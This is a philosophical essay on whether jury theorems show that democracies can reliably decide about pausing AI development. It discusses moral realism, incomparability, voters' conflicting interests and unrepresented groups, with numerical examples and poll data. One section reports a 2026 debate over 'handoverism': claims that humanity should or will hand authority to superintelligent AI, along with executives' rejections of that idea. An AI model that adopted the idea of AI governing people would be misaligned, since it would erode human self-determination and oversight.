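The philosopher Christoph Schamberger accepts that all three of Goodin and Spiekermann's standards are independent of the vote, but argues that the theorem's other conditions fail whichever standard we choose. He focuses on elected legislatures, but thinks similar points apply to ordinary voters.

His argument against combining the theorem with moral realism has four premises and a conclusion:

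1. If moral realism is true, moral facts do not constantly change or differ from country to country.
2. If real democracies also meet the theorem's conditions, their decisions are almost always correct.
3. Democracies should therefore reach strikingly similar decisions.
4. In fact, majorities often change their minds, and different legislatures make opposite decisions about issues such as euthanasia and drugs.
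5. So if moral realism is true, real democracies do not meet the theorem's conditions. Either their voters are not competent, or some other condition fails.

This conclusion is compatible with there being a correct answer about pausing AI. Schamberger argues that democracies are not reliable at finding moral facts, not that there are none.

The premise that decisions would almost always be correct comes from Condorcet's original theorem. If each of 600 legislators is independently right with probability 0.55, the majority is right with probability over 0.99. Two such legislatures facing the same question would disagree only about 2 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, frequent disagreement is good evidence that moral truths don't exist.

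But legislators can share misleading evidence. Suppose that on 70 per cent of questions the evidence is good and each member is right with probability 0.6, while on the other 30 per cent it is misleading and each is right with probability 0.4. An individual member is then right 54 per cent of the time. A 600-member majority is nearly always right when the evidence is good and nearly always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 70 per cent of the time. If two countries are misled independently of each other, their legislatures will disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of decisions, even though each is considerably more reliable than its average member.

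Schamberger considers a weaker claim of this kind, that democracies are merely more likely to be right than other governments. He answers that democracies' decisions vary too much to support even that. The example suggests that this goes too far, because legislatures that often disagree can still be moderately reliable, even though they can't be nearly infallible.

Defenders of democracy might also hope that young democracies will converge as they mature. Schamberger replies that countries can converge on a mistake, and cites the recent rise of nationalism as a likely example. A law might also be better if more people accept it, in which case the best law would depend partly on local opinion. He thinks this could explain small differences between countries but not opposite policies, since popularity can't make an unjust law just.

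Conventionalists and majoritarians expect countries to differ, so the argument from disagreement doesn't affect them. Schamberger has a separate argument against applying the theorem on their standards:

1. On these views, a decision is correct if it fits the community's prevailing norms or the majority's point of view.
2. Only some legislators try to vote that way. Others follow their consciences, their party or their own idea of the national interest.
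3. Legislators who follow their consciences will choose the correct option only by coincidence, so they are not competent by this standard. Those who know what the community's values recommend but vote with their party are not sincere.
4. We therefore can't expect legislators to be both competent and sincere, so the theorem doesn't show that their decisions are likely to be correct.

Whether this defeats the theorem depends on the mixture of motives. Suppose the public's values favour a pause. In a legislature of 100, 50 members try to follow those values and each succeed with probability 0.9. Another 30 follow their consciences and split evenly, and 20 obey a party that opposes the pause. The expected vote in favour is 45 + 15 + 0 = 60, so the legislature will probably make the correct decision. If the party controls 50 members and only 20 follow public values, the expected vote falls to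 18 + 15 + 0 = 33. Schamberger is right that we can't assume the mixture is favourable, but it sometimes will be.

He also objects that these standards leave too little room for criticism. If most people in a country approve of a policy, a majoritarian has to call it correct there, and a foreigner with different values can't call it incorrect. This is especially awkward for AI. If one country's values favour pausing and another's favour racing ahead, both would be making the correct decision, even though the second country's decision could kill everyone in the first. The standards would be hard to apply to the whole world instead, because it has far fewer shared norms than a single country does and nobody has asked what most people in it think.

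### Why AI laws differ

AI laws look like a good example of the disagreement Schamberger describes. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. By the end of 2025, the US Congress had passed nothing comparable. China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023.

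Government agencies issued the Chinese rules, and China doesn't hold competitive national elections, so the rules aren't evidence about the reliability of democratic voting. The comparison between Europe and the United States is more relevant, but Congress didn't consider the European law and vote against it. Bills can fail because nobody brings them to a vote. The Senate did vote on a related question in July 2025, deciding 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI.

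Some American states have also passed laws that resemble parts of the European one. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, whereas the European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. This tenfold difference in thresholds doesn't suggest that legislators in Brussels and Sacramento have opposite moral views.

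Two countries can make opposite decisions about pausing AI development and both be correct, even though the same moral facts apply to both. Suppose moral realism is true, and a catastrophe really would be 200 times as bad as a ten-year delay, which counts as 1 unit of harm. A country with most of the leading developers could reduce the risk by 5 percentage points by pausing. It should pause, because this would prevent an expected 10 units of harm and cause only 1. A country with few developers would reduce the risk by only 0.1 points, which prevents an expected 0.2 units. Its pause would also cause less harm, but if that harm is 0.3 units, it should not pause alone.

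Schamberger doubts that circumstances can explain most of the differences between democracies. He imagines British and American legislators swapping seats for some years. They already know each other's country well, and they will settle there permanently with their families, so they will have to live with their decisions. He expects the British politicians to increase American spending on health care and cut military spending, even though America's circumstances would not have changed. Similarly, if members of the European Parliament took over Congress, they would probably pass stricter AI laws.

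The new members would bring their own forecasts as well as their own values. They might see more danger in AI than American politicians do, or expect regulation to slow innovation less. Their interests might differ too, since a law that slows American companies harms Europe less than it harms the United States.

If circumstances explain the difference between two laws, both legislatures may have been right. If one legislature made a bad forecast, it was wrong, and Schamberger can fairly count this as a failure to find the correct option. But that legislature failed to predict a policy's effects, which isn't evidence against moral facts or people's ability to recognise them. AI laws are therefore weak evidence of moral error.

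### Handing decisions to AI

People who agreed on every forecast about AI might still disagree about whether to hand authority to it. Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (25 November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. People who hold this view argue that if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing would be irrational or even unethical. They compare it to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, disagreed: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

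Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as saying society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Amodei distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its original story. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's earlier writing that he supports a handover.

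Part of this quarrel is about what will happen. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, uses the title of an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), to name the industry's expectation that AI will take over the running of society. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry share an intuition that this is inevitable, but do not necessarily think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI company who expects a superintelligent AI to rule humanity, but said that this was "not my preferred outcome". Evidence that people could keep control of such systems might change his forecast without changing his values.

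The rival executives' public statements are also closer to each other than the argument suggests. Castro notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", which resembles what Amodei says. The clearer disagreement about values is between Amodei's stated position and the views of the employees Mills describes.

Suppose both sides became certain that an AI government would prevent 100,000 deaths a year and never abuse its power. Someone who judges governments only by their results would accept it, but someone who thinks people have a right to make their own mistakes might still refuse. Mills reports that Amodei has said people will sometimes want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. More research on AI would not settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree on what the AI government would do.

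If moral realism is true, one of them is wrong about how much self-government matters. On the majoritarian standard, a handover would currently be incorrect because, according to Williams, it is extremely unpopular with the public. Conventionalists would probably agree, because democratic countries don't usually accept rule by an autocrat, however competent.

Estlund's distinction between experts and bosses also applies here. Even if an AI knew better than anyone what society should do, it wouldn't follow that it had a right to decide. *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* makes a more controversial claim about moral expertise. Estlund imagines a deck of 1,000 cards with a moral statement on each, 999 of which are true. You draw one that says physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks it would be consistent to believe the card is almost certainly correct and still not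 accept what it says, because it doesn't seem right to you.

If this is correct, people could refuse to adopt the moral judgments of a nearly infallible AI or majority. It is hard to see how someone could be 99.9 per cent sure of a moral claim and give it no weight when deciding what to do. But the objection to AI rule doesn't depend on the card example, because you can accept an adviser's judgment without letting the adviser govern you.

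The dispute matters for a pause because some people see no other way to avoid a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that the only alternative to a handover he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI. If he is right, a voter could have a reason to pause even if there were no risk of extinction. Suppose superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a handover, and a pause would halve that chance but cause a loss of 1 unit. A voter who thinks a handover would be a loss of 10 units should support the pause, because it would prevent an expected loss of 2.5 units. A voter who agrees with every forecast but thinks a handover would be harmless should oppose it.

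## Options that no fact ranks as better or worse

Moral realists can believe that some policies are better than others without believing that moral facts rank every pair. In the example of the ten-year pause, where the break-even figure is 20, the facts might establish only that a catastrophe would be between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as the delay. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret such cases, and what voters could discover depends on which interpretation is right.

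### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Raz's example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as a clarinettist. Many philosophers say "incommensurable" instead, but others use that word for things that cannot be measured in a common unit, even when one is plainly better.

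An exact tie is different because a small advantage breaks it. If two vaccines differ only in the colour of their labels, a small discount on one makes it the better buy. Ignorance is different too. Doctors may not know which of two drugs saves more lives, but they can find out by running a trial. If Raz is right, no amount of information would let us rank the two careers.

Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that many of these options are comparable because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor because he is clearly more creative. Chang holds that one small change in one respect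 can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics have questioned this argument, and many small changes might together make a pair incomparable even if no single change does.

John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness in the word "better". In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Broome compares a reddish orange with colours that range from pure red to bluish purple. The reds are definitely redder than the orange and the purples definitely aren't, but some colours in between are borderline. People could draw a sharp line in many places, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true wherever they draw it. For the pause, each figure from 10 to 1,000 would be an acceptable way to make "better" precise. Pausing is better on some of these figures and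 worse on others, so it is neither definitely better nor definitely worse.

Broome once argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability or parity. His argument relied on the principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, and Y is either better than X or a borderline case of being better, then Y is definitely better. Luke Elson found a counterexample. Elson prefers to holiday in large countries, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and France is a borderline case of being better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, which contradicts the first result. Broome accepts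 the counterexample but still thinks that vagueness explains the gaps in "better". As one option slowly improves, it seems to come gradually closer to being better than the other, which is easier to explain if the boundary is vague.

| Relation between pausing and proceeding | "Pausing is better" | "Proceeding is better" | "They are equally good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | False | False | True |
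| Ignorance | True or false, but nobody knows which | True or false, but nobody knows which | True or false, but nobody knows which |
| Incomparability | False | False | False, and no other comparison holds |
| Parity | False | False | False, but the two are on a par |
| Vagueness | Not definitely true or false | Not definitely true or false | Not definitely true |

### The small-improvement argument

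The best-known argument for gaps in the ranking uses a small improvement to one option. Suppose everyone agrees on the forecasts for a ten-year pause and for proceeding. "Pause-plus" is the same pause with an exemption for one harmless project that will make hearing aids slightly better.

1. Pausing is not better than proceeding, and proceeding is not better than pausing.
2. Pause-plus is better than pausing.
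3. Pause-plus is not better than proceeding.
4. If pausing and proceeding were equally good, anything better than pausing would also be better than proceeding.
5. So pausing and proceeding are not equally good, and neither is better.

The fourth step relies on the fact that if two options are equally good, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other, just as adding a gram to one side of balanced scales tips them. If better hearing aids make no difference to a choice between helping millions of patients and avoiding a risk of extinction, the two options were not equally good.

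The main objection is that the options may have a ranking we don't know. Perhaps proceeding is better by 3 units, though nobody can tell. Better hearing aids add only 0.001 units, so pause-plus is still worse than proceeding, as the third step allows. But the first step would then be false, and people would have mistaken their inability to find the better option for the absence of one.

Chang replies that ignorance can't explain every case. Someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may judge that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee. It is hard to see what they could be missing. Chang also imagines a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither shows more talent. The members have positive evidence for this conclusion, and a critic who says they are wrong should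 explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

The drinks example doesn't help much with AI, because nobody has the authority over the value of human survival that they have over their own taste in tea. Chang's committee is a closer comparison, but no public body has studied a pause as thoroughly as that committee studied its candidates. Even so, the objection has a consequence that could be true but is hard to believe. If the ranking is complete and everyone agrees on the forecasts, then an exact figure, perhaps 37.2, measures how much worse a catastrophe is than the delay, and no argument so far has revealed it.

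Even if ignorance isn't the explanation, the argument may not establish incomparability. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that it doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. If "better" is vague, it may be indeterminate whether pausing is better, and a minor benefit needn't settle it. Some philosophers go further and argue that "better" works like "taller", so that of any two options, one must be at least as good as the other. The small-improvement argument therefore makes a gap in the ranking plausible but doesn't prove that there is one or what kind it is.

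### Why the graded standard needs a complete ranking

Under the graded standard in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some mistakes are worse than others. The standard assigns a number V(a, s) to each option a in each state of the world s, and measures a group's performance by the expected value of the option it chooses. For example, when a catastrophe is 200 times as bad as the delay, pausing is worth 9 units more than proceeding. If proceeding counts as zero, a group that pauses with probability 0.9 has an expected score of 8.1.

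Graded correctness allows options to be neither simply right nor simply wrong, but it still ranks every pair of options, because it gives each one a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. If neither pausing nor proceeding is better, they must have the same number. Pause-plus is better than pausing, so it must have a higher number than both. But the third step of the argument denies that pause-plus is better than proceeding. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, makes the general point that numbers can't represent incommensurable items even if they are meant to show only the order.

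A jury theorem can still use a weaker standard. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that choosing an option is justified if no alternative is better. Andersson and Herlitz illustrate this with fruit. If a pear is better than an orange, and an apple is incommensurable with both, you can reasonably choose the apple or the pear but not the orange. Scoring acceptable options 1 and the others 0 gives a standard that exists before the vote. However, a group that meets this standard has only avoided options that are worse than something else on the list.

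### A vote on four policies

Suppose voters choose among four AI policies. The last column gives the probability that each voter chooses the policy.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Delay to new medicines | Probability of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global pause | 5% | Ten years | 0.33 |
| Pause with a military exemption | 8% | Ten years | 0.20 |
| Development with inspections | 10% | None | 0.27 |
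| Development without inspections | 12% | None | 0.20 |

If only delay and risk matter, the pause with an exemption is worse than the global pause, because it causes the same delay and leaves more risk. Development without inspections is likewise worse than development with them. These two worse policies are dominated, meaning that each has an alternative that is at least as good in every respect and better in one. We assume that no fact ranks the global pause as better or worse than development with inspections.

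A single voter chooses a dominated policy 40 per cent of the time. If 1,001 people vote independently and the policy with the most votes wins, the chance that a dominated policy wins is less than one in a million. The electorate is therefore far better than its members at avoiding clear mistakes. This depends on there being few acceptable policies. If the other 60 per cent of the vote were spread evenly over four acceptable policies, each would get about 15 per cent, and a dominated policy would probably win with 20 per cent.

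The global pause has a probability of about 0.99 of beating development with inspections, but this isn't evidence that it is better. Voters may lean towards it because the news that month was about dangerous AI models. If the news had been about cancer drugs, they might have leaned equally towards development with inspections, which would then have won just as reliably. A larger electorate makes the winner easier to predict, but it doesn't make the result more likely to be correct, because no fact ranks either of these two options above the other.

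Goodin and Spiekermann list the possibility of several true answers as a potential limitation of jury theorems. Their standard for a correct decision, which Schamberger (2021) quotes in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, is that voters "select the best alternative among the alternatives offered for choice". If two policies are equally good and better than the rest, choosing either meets this standard, and a voter's competence is the probability of choosing one of the two. If two policies are incomparable, neither is at least as good as the other, so neither is the best, and the standard needs Sen's amendment. Meeting the amended standard can still be valuable, since, as Schamberger notes, incorrect options usually outnumber correct ones even when several are equally correct. For example, an electorate that reliably chose one of the two acceptable policies out of 20 would have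 done well.

If Broome is right, the question of which remaining policy is better still has some content, though its answer is indeterminate. Suppose the two policies are in a run-off and each voter chooses the pause with probability 0.6. If a catastrophe is 200 times as bad as the delay, the pause is correct, each voter's competence is 0.6, and a large majority is almost certainly right. If it is 15 times as bad, the other policy is correct, competence is 0.4, and the majority is almost certainly wrong. Both figures are acceptable ways of making "better" precise, so it is indeterminate whether the electorate is reliable.

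On Raz's and Chang's views, voters could discover that neither policy is better, but the government would have to ask them two questions: "Is the pause better than development with inspections?" and "Is development with inspections better than the pause?" The correct answer to both is no, and a large, competent electorate would probably give it. An ordinary ballot can't show this answer, because voters who think neither policy is better still have to choose one.

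A series of votes can also lead to a bad result even if no single vote is a mistake. Suppose a country rejects a global pause in January in favour of development with inspections. By June, other countries will agree only to a pause with a military exemption. This pause is less risky than development with inspections but causes a delay, so again neither option is better, and this time voters choose the pause. The country ends up with a worse policy than the one it rejected in January. Broome suggests that someone who rejects an option when neither is better should also reject worse versions of it later, unless they come to disown the original decision. This is reasonable advice for a person, but it is harder for an electorate to follow, because the majority in June may include many people who voted for the pause in January.

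### Faster medicine and the risk of extinction

Some hard choices about AI are between options that can be ranked. Suppose a ten-year pause would delay treatments that prevent a million deaths a year, so 10 million more people would die of illness. About 8 billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of extinction by 0.125 percentage points would save the same number of lives in expectation. Suppose also that the permissible moral views all count a death by extinction as between one and 100 times as bad as a death from illness, perhaps because extinction also prevents future generations. Then the pause is definitely right if it cuts the risk by more than 0.125 points and definitely wrong if it cuts the risk by less than 0.00125 points. The permissible views disagree only when the reduction is between these figures.

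A pause that cut the risk by 5 points would be far outside this range, so the correct answer would be clear despite the imprecise values. If AI would instead prevent 20 million deaths a year, the range would run from 0.025 to 2.5 points, and a pause that cut the risk by 1 point would fall inside it. Whether the choice has a correct answer can therefore depend on the forecasts. Someone may find the choice impossible because of uncertainty about medicine or the risk, which better evidence could reduce, rather than because the moral facts leave it unsettled.

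Gaps are more likely to matter when the question is how long to pause. Suppose each year of delay does 0.1 units of harm, the first year cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and each further year cuts it by half as much as the year before. If a catastrophe is 15 units bad, the first year prevents an expected loss of 0.15 units and is worthwhile, but the second prevents only 0.075 and is not. If a catastrophe is 1,000 units bad, the first seven years are each worthwhile, but the eighth is not. When every figure from 15 to 1,000 is permissible, not pausing is definitely a mistake, and so is pausing for eight years, but no fact determines which length from one to seven years is best.

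## Shared interests and conflicts over gains and losses

A pause might save one person's job and delay another's cancer treatment. These two people could want different policies even if they agreed on every forecast and shared the same moral views. The examples so far have mostly left out this kind of conflict, because they treated the harm of a pause as a single total, as if everyone bore it equally.

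A choice between actions most clearly has a correct option when everyone wants the same thing. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) gives the example of a group choosing between two day trips. If everyone wants the cheaper trip, that trip is the correct choice, even if people disagree about which one is cheaper. The group could equally well vote on the factual claim that the first trip satisfies their preferences better than the second.

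The shared-interest assumption is that the same option is best for every voter. If it holds, nobody has to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. There may still be a correct answer when the assumption fails. A moral realist can think a pause in AI development is right even though it harms some people, just as a tax can be fair even though some people pay more than they get back. But anyone who wants to apply a jury theorem then has to explain what makes an option best for a group whose members have different interests.

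### Who expects to gain and lose

In an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 US adults by Axios and the research company CivicScience, people expected AI to increase economic growth but not jobs (Berkowitz 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). If they are right, company owners will gain more than people who live on their wages, and a pause would help many workers at the owners' expense. The two groups overlap, since many workers own shares through their pensions.

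The same person can also have interests on both sides. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are optimistic about AI's scientific advances but concerned about jobs, and that they want to slow development without stopping it. A lorry driver with Parkinson's disease, for example, might have good reason both to hope AI leads to better treatments and to worry about losing work to it.

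Other surveys found that more people have a negative view of AI than a positive one. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that selected people at random, including these three:

| Survey of US adults, 2026 | People surveyed | Negative view | Positive view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
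| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good than harm |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 2,545 | 57% say AI is bad for society | 42% say it is good for society |

These majorities don't show that most people would lose from AI. Someone can tell Ipsos that AI is bad for society and still expect to profit from it. Differences of opinion also don't always reflect conflicts of interest. In a September 2026 poll, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A Democrat and a Republican with the same job and health have similar stakes in AI, so this gap probably reflects different beliefs.

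The October poll contains better evidence of a conflict. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the US, and a larger share opposed building them in their own communities. Some people would apparently accept a data centre elsewhere in the country but not near their homes.

Age and illness can divide people even if all they want is to survive. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that the old and the seriously ill have the least time to wait for new treatments. Suppose AI would quickly provide treatments that greatly extend life, but with a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone first. A ten-year pause would cut that chance to 5 per cent. With a pause, a person receives the treatments only if they survive the ten years and no catastrophe follows.

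| Person | Chance of surviving ten years of pause | Chance of receiving the treatments without a pause | Chance with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Healthy 60-year-old | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| Frail 85-year-old | 25% | 90% | 24% |
| Patient with a fatal disease | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The pause improves the odds only for people who have more than about a 95 per cent chance of surviving the ten years. The 20-year-old should want it and the other three should not, although all four accept the same forecasts and have the same goal.

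### A correct answer for each voter

Some theorists have replaced the single correct option with one for each voter. In *Epistemic network injustice*, Spiekermann (2020) traces this idea to a 1986 paper by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. The philosopher Alvin Goldman later developed a similar idea independently, and in *The Condorcet jury theorem and voter-specific truth*, List and Spiekermann (2016) formalized it. A voter's correct option might be the one that best serves their interests, and their competence is then the probability that they vote for it. The correct option for the group is the one that is correct for most of its members.

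If the correct option is the one that serves most people's interests, a vote on AI policy has a correct answer whenever such an option exists, because people have those interests before they vote. This standard resembles moral majoritarianism, but it depends on what would benefit most people, whatever their values are.

Suppose 60 per cent of voters would benefit from a pause, the other 40 per cent would be better off without one, and everyone judges their own interest correctly with probability 0.7. The pause gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of the vote from people who would benefit, and 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 per cent from people who wrongly think they would. Its expected share is therefore 54 per cent. With 1,001 independent voters, it wins with probability of about 0.997. The majority almost certainly chooses the option that is better for most people, even though each person votes only on their own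 interest.

The larger group can still lose if the smaller one is better informed. If the 60 per cent who gain from the pause vote in their own interest with probability 0.55, and the 40 per cent who lose from it do so with probability 0.8, the pause gets 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 41 per cent of the vote. Its defeat becomes more certain as the electorate grows.

Goodin and Spiekermann (2014), in *Epistemic Solidarity as a Political Strategy*, derived the condition for the larger group to win. In effect, its share of the electorate multiplied by how far its competence exceeds one half must be greater than the same product for the smaller group. When everyone's competence is 0.7, the products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the larger group and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for the smaller. In the unequal case they are 0.03 and 0.12, so the larger group loses. Against opponents with a competence of 0.8, the 60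 per cent would need a competence above 0.7 to win.

Such a gap in competence is plausible for AI. Spiekermann observes that even people who are certain of their goals can struggle to tell which policy will achieve them. A call-centre worker might want a secure job but not know whether a pause would protect it or make the company lose business to foreign rivals. The owner of an AI company can pay analysts to study the question.

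Goodin and Spiekermann suggest that members of the larger group could hold their own ballot first and then all vote for whichever option won. In one of their examples, 100 ordinary people who are each right with probability 0.51 face an elite of 21 who are each right with probability 0.7. If everyone votes separately, the option that suits the 100 has a 28 per cent chance of winning. With a preliminary ballot, its chance rises to 58 per cent.

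This remedy requires people to know who shares their interests. Two people may support the same policy for opposite reasons, so a shared opinion about a pause is weak evidence of a shared interest. The smaller group can also use the strategy, and Spiekermann's simulations suggest that elites may often be better at finding their allies. In the example of the 60 and 40 per cent, the pause would get 33 per cent of the vote if only the 40 per cent pooled their judgments and voted together.

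Unselfish voters can also upset the result. Suppose everyone knows what would benefit them, but a third of the 60 per cent who would gain from a pause vote against it for the sake of people who are ill. The pause then gets only 40 per cent. Judged by what benefits most people, the electorate has made a mistake, but that seems an odd criticism of people who knowingly gave something up for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether a democracy does better when voters judge their own interests or the common good.

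### Small gains and large losses

The number of people who benefit from an option doesn't measure how much each person would gain or lose. Suppose 55 per cent of people would gain 1 unit each if AI development proceeded, and 45 per cent would lose 3 units each. If everyone judges their own interest perfectly and votes for it, proceeding wins by 55 to 45. For every 100 people, those who benefit gain 55 units in total and the others lose 135, a net loss of 80.

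If the correct option is instead the one with the highest total value, the majority has chosen the wrong one. Which standard to use is a moral question. A utilitarian, who thinks we should maximise total wellbeing, would use the total. Someone else could object that this standard might justify harming most people to benefit a few enormously.

If the gains and losses are in money, compensation could remove the conflict. Suppose development stops, each of the 45 losers pays 2 units, and the 55 winners share the resulting 90 units, receiving about 1.6 each. Everyone is then better off than if development had proceeded. But people whose jobs AI threatens would have to pay the people who hoped to profit from it, which many would find unfair. Compensation also wouldn't work if the losers stood to lose their lives.

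A government that wants to maximise the total needs to know how much is at stake for each side, but an ordinary ballot doesn't record this. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, proved that very poor information about individuals can be enough if there are many of them. Suppose each person reports how much they would gain or lose from proceeding, with a typical error of 10 units. A single report is then almost useless, since the true average is a loss of 0.8. But if 10,000 people report, with independent, unbiased errors, the typical error in the average is 10 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.1, so the average report will almost certainly show a loss.

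People may also use different scales, so that one person's 3 units are worth more than another's. Pivato's theorem allows for this too. It has four main conditions:

- It makes sense in principle to compare one person's gains with another's.
- Differences between people's scales are independent of each other and average out.
- Errors in the reports are also independent and average out.
- Gains and losses are not so extreme that a few people dominate the total.

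In one of Pivato's examples, which uses a scale from −9 to 9, a population of 600,000 has a 99 per cent chance of choosing an option whose average value is within 0.2 units of the best available.

An AI policy vote could easily fail these conditions. If an advertising campaign leads everyone to overestimate their gain from AI by 1 unit, the average report changes from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 0.2, and asking more people won't correct the error. People would also have a reason to exaggerate. Pivato discusses a partial remedy in which each person's reports are rescaled so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. However, if the only options are pausing and proceeding, this turns the reports back into ordinary votes and removes the information about who has more at stake.

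Majority voting can also maximise the total without any reports. Pivato shows that it does so in a choice between two options if the mean and median gains are both positive or both negative. In a large population, this condition is very likely to hold if people's gains follow a bell curve, whose mean and median are the same. The condition fails in the example because the median person gains 1 unit while the mean is a loss of 0.8. If each winner gained 2 units and each loser lost 2, the total would rise by 110 − 90 = 20 units for every 100 people, and the majority would be right. Majority voting is therefore a poor guide to the total if AI makes most people slightly richer but ruins the careers of a large minority.

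Turnout may correct some of this. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* proves that majority rule maximises total welfare in large elections if voting is voluntary and takes some effort, because people with more at stake are more likely to vote. Suppose that, in every 100 people, 55 would gain 1 unit from proceeding and 45 would lose 3. If 20 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second vote, proceeding loses by 27 votes to 11. But people also fail to vote for other reasons. A patient, for example, may have more to lose from a pause than almost anyone but be too ill to vote.

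### People who cannot vote

In Condorcet's theorem, adding voters makes a group better at finding an option that was already correct. But when the correct option depends on the voters' own interests, adding voters can change which option is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the correct option in such cases a "moving target". Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and 60 per cent of them would benefit from proceeding rather than pausing, so proceeding is correct for this electorate. Then 30 million people from neighbouring countries join the vote, and only 30 per cent of them would benefit from proceeding. Now proceeding benefits only 15 million of the 40 million voters, so pausing is correct.

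People could define the correct answer by deciding in advance whose interests count. If all 40 million people count, a pause is correct no matter who votes. A larger random sample of the 40 million would be more likely to vote for the pause, but a larger sample from the first country alone would be more likely to wrongly reject it.

Another moral question is whose interests should count, which matters a great deal when one country develops a technology that could harm all the others. Suppose proceeding with the technology would bring the world benefits of 100 units and an expected loss of 150 from a possible catastrophe. A leading country with 4 per cent of the world's population might get half the benefits but suffer only 4 per cent of the loss. That country would have an expected net gain of 50 − 6 = 44 units, while everyone else would have an expected net loss of 144 − 50 = 94. If its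 citizens share the gains evenly and judge their own interests perfectly, they will all vote for a policy that makes the world worse off.

Children can't vote either, although they would probably gain from a pause for the same reason as the healthy 20-year-old. Parents might vote with their children in mind, but a childless patient doesn't have that reason to favor a pause.

People who are not yet born are a harder case, because the decision affects whether they will ever exist. If only people who will actually exist count, the membership of the group depends on the result of the vote. If everyone who might exist counts, possible people could be numerous enough to decide every question. If a pause harmed all 8 billion people alive today but slightly improved the prospects of 800 billion possible people, it would suit 99 per cent of the combined group, however large the harm to the living.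 Adding up gains and losses would account for the size of that harm, but the total would still depend heavily on how much weight possible people receive.

### Everyone's interest in survival

Someone could reply that these conflicts are minor because everyone has an interest in avoiding extinction. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The rest presumably want to survive too. If voters cared only about survival, the policy with the lowest risk of extinction would be correct for all of them, like the cheaper day trip.

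But people have other goals, and agreement on the worst outcome doesn't determine how much to give up to avoid it. Suppose a worker, a shareholder and a patient all think that cutting the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point is worth 1 unit. The worker would lose nothing from a pause, the shareholder would lose 3 units and the patient would lose 20. A pause that cut the risk by 1 point would benefit only the worker, and one that cut it by 5 points would also benefit the shareholder. It would benefit all three only if it cut the risk by more than 20 points.

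A policy that imposes smaller losses could satisfy everyone more easily. If a safety test cut the risk by 1 point and nobody lost more than half a unit, all three should support it. A shared fear of extinction can therefore give some questions about AI a correct answer, but not every question about a pause that imposes large losses.

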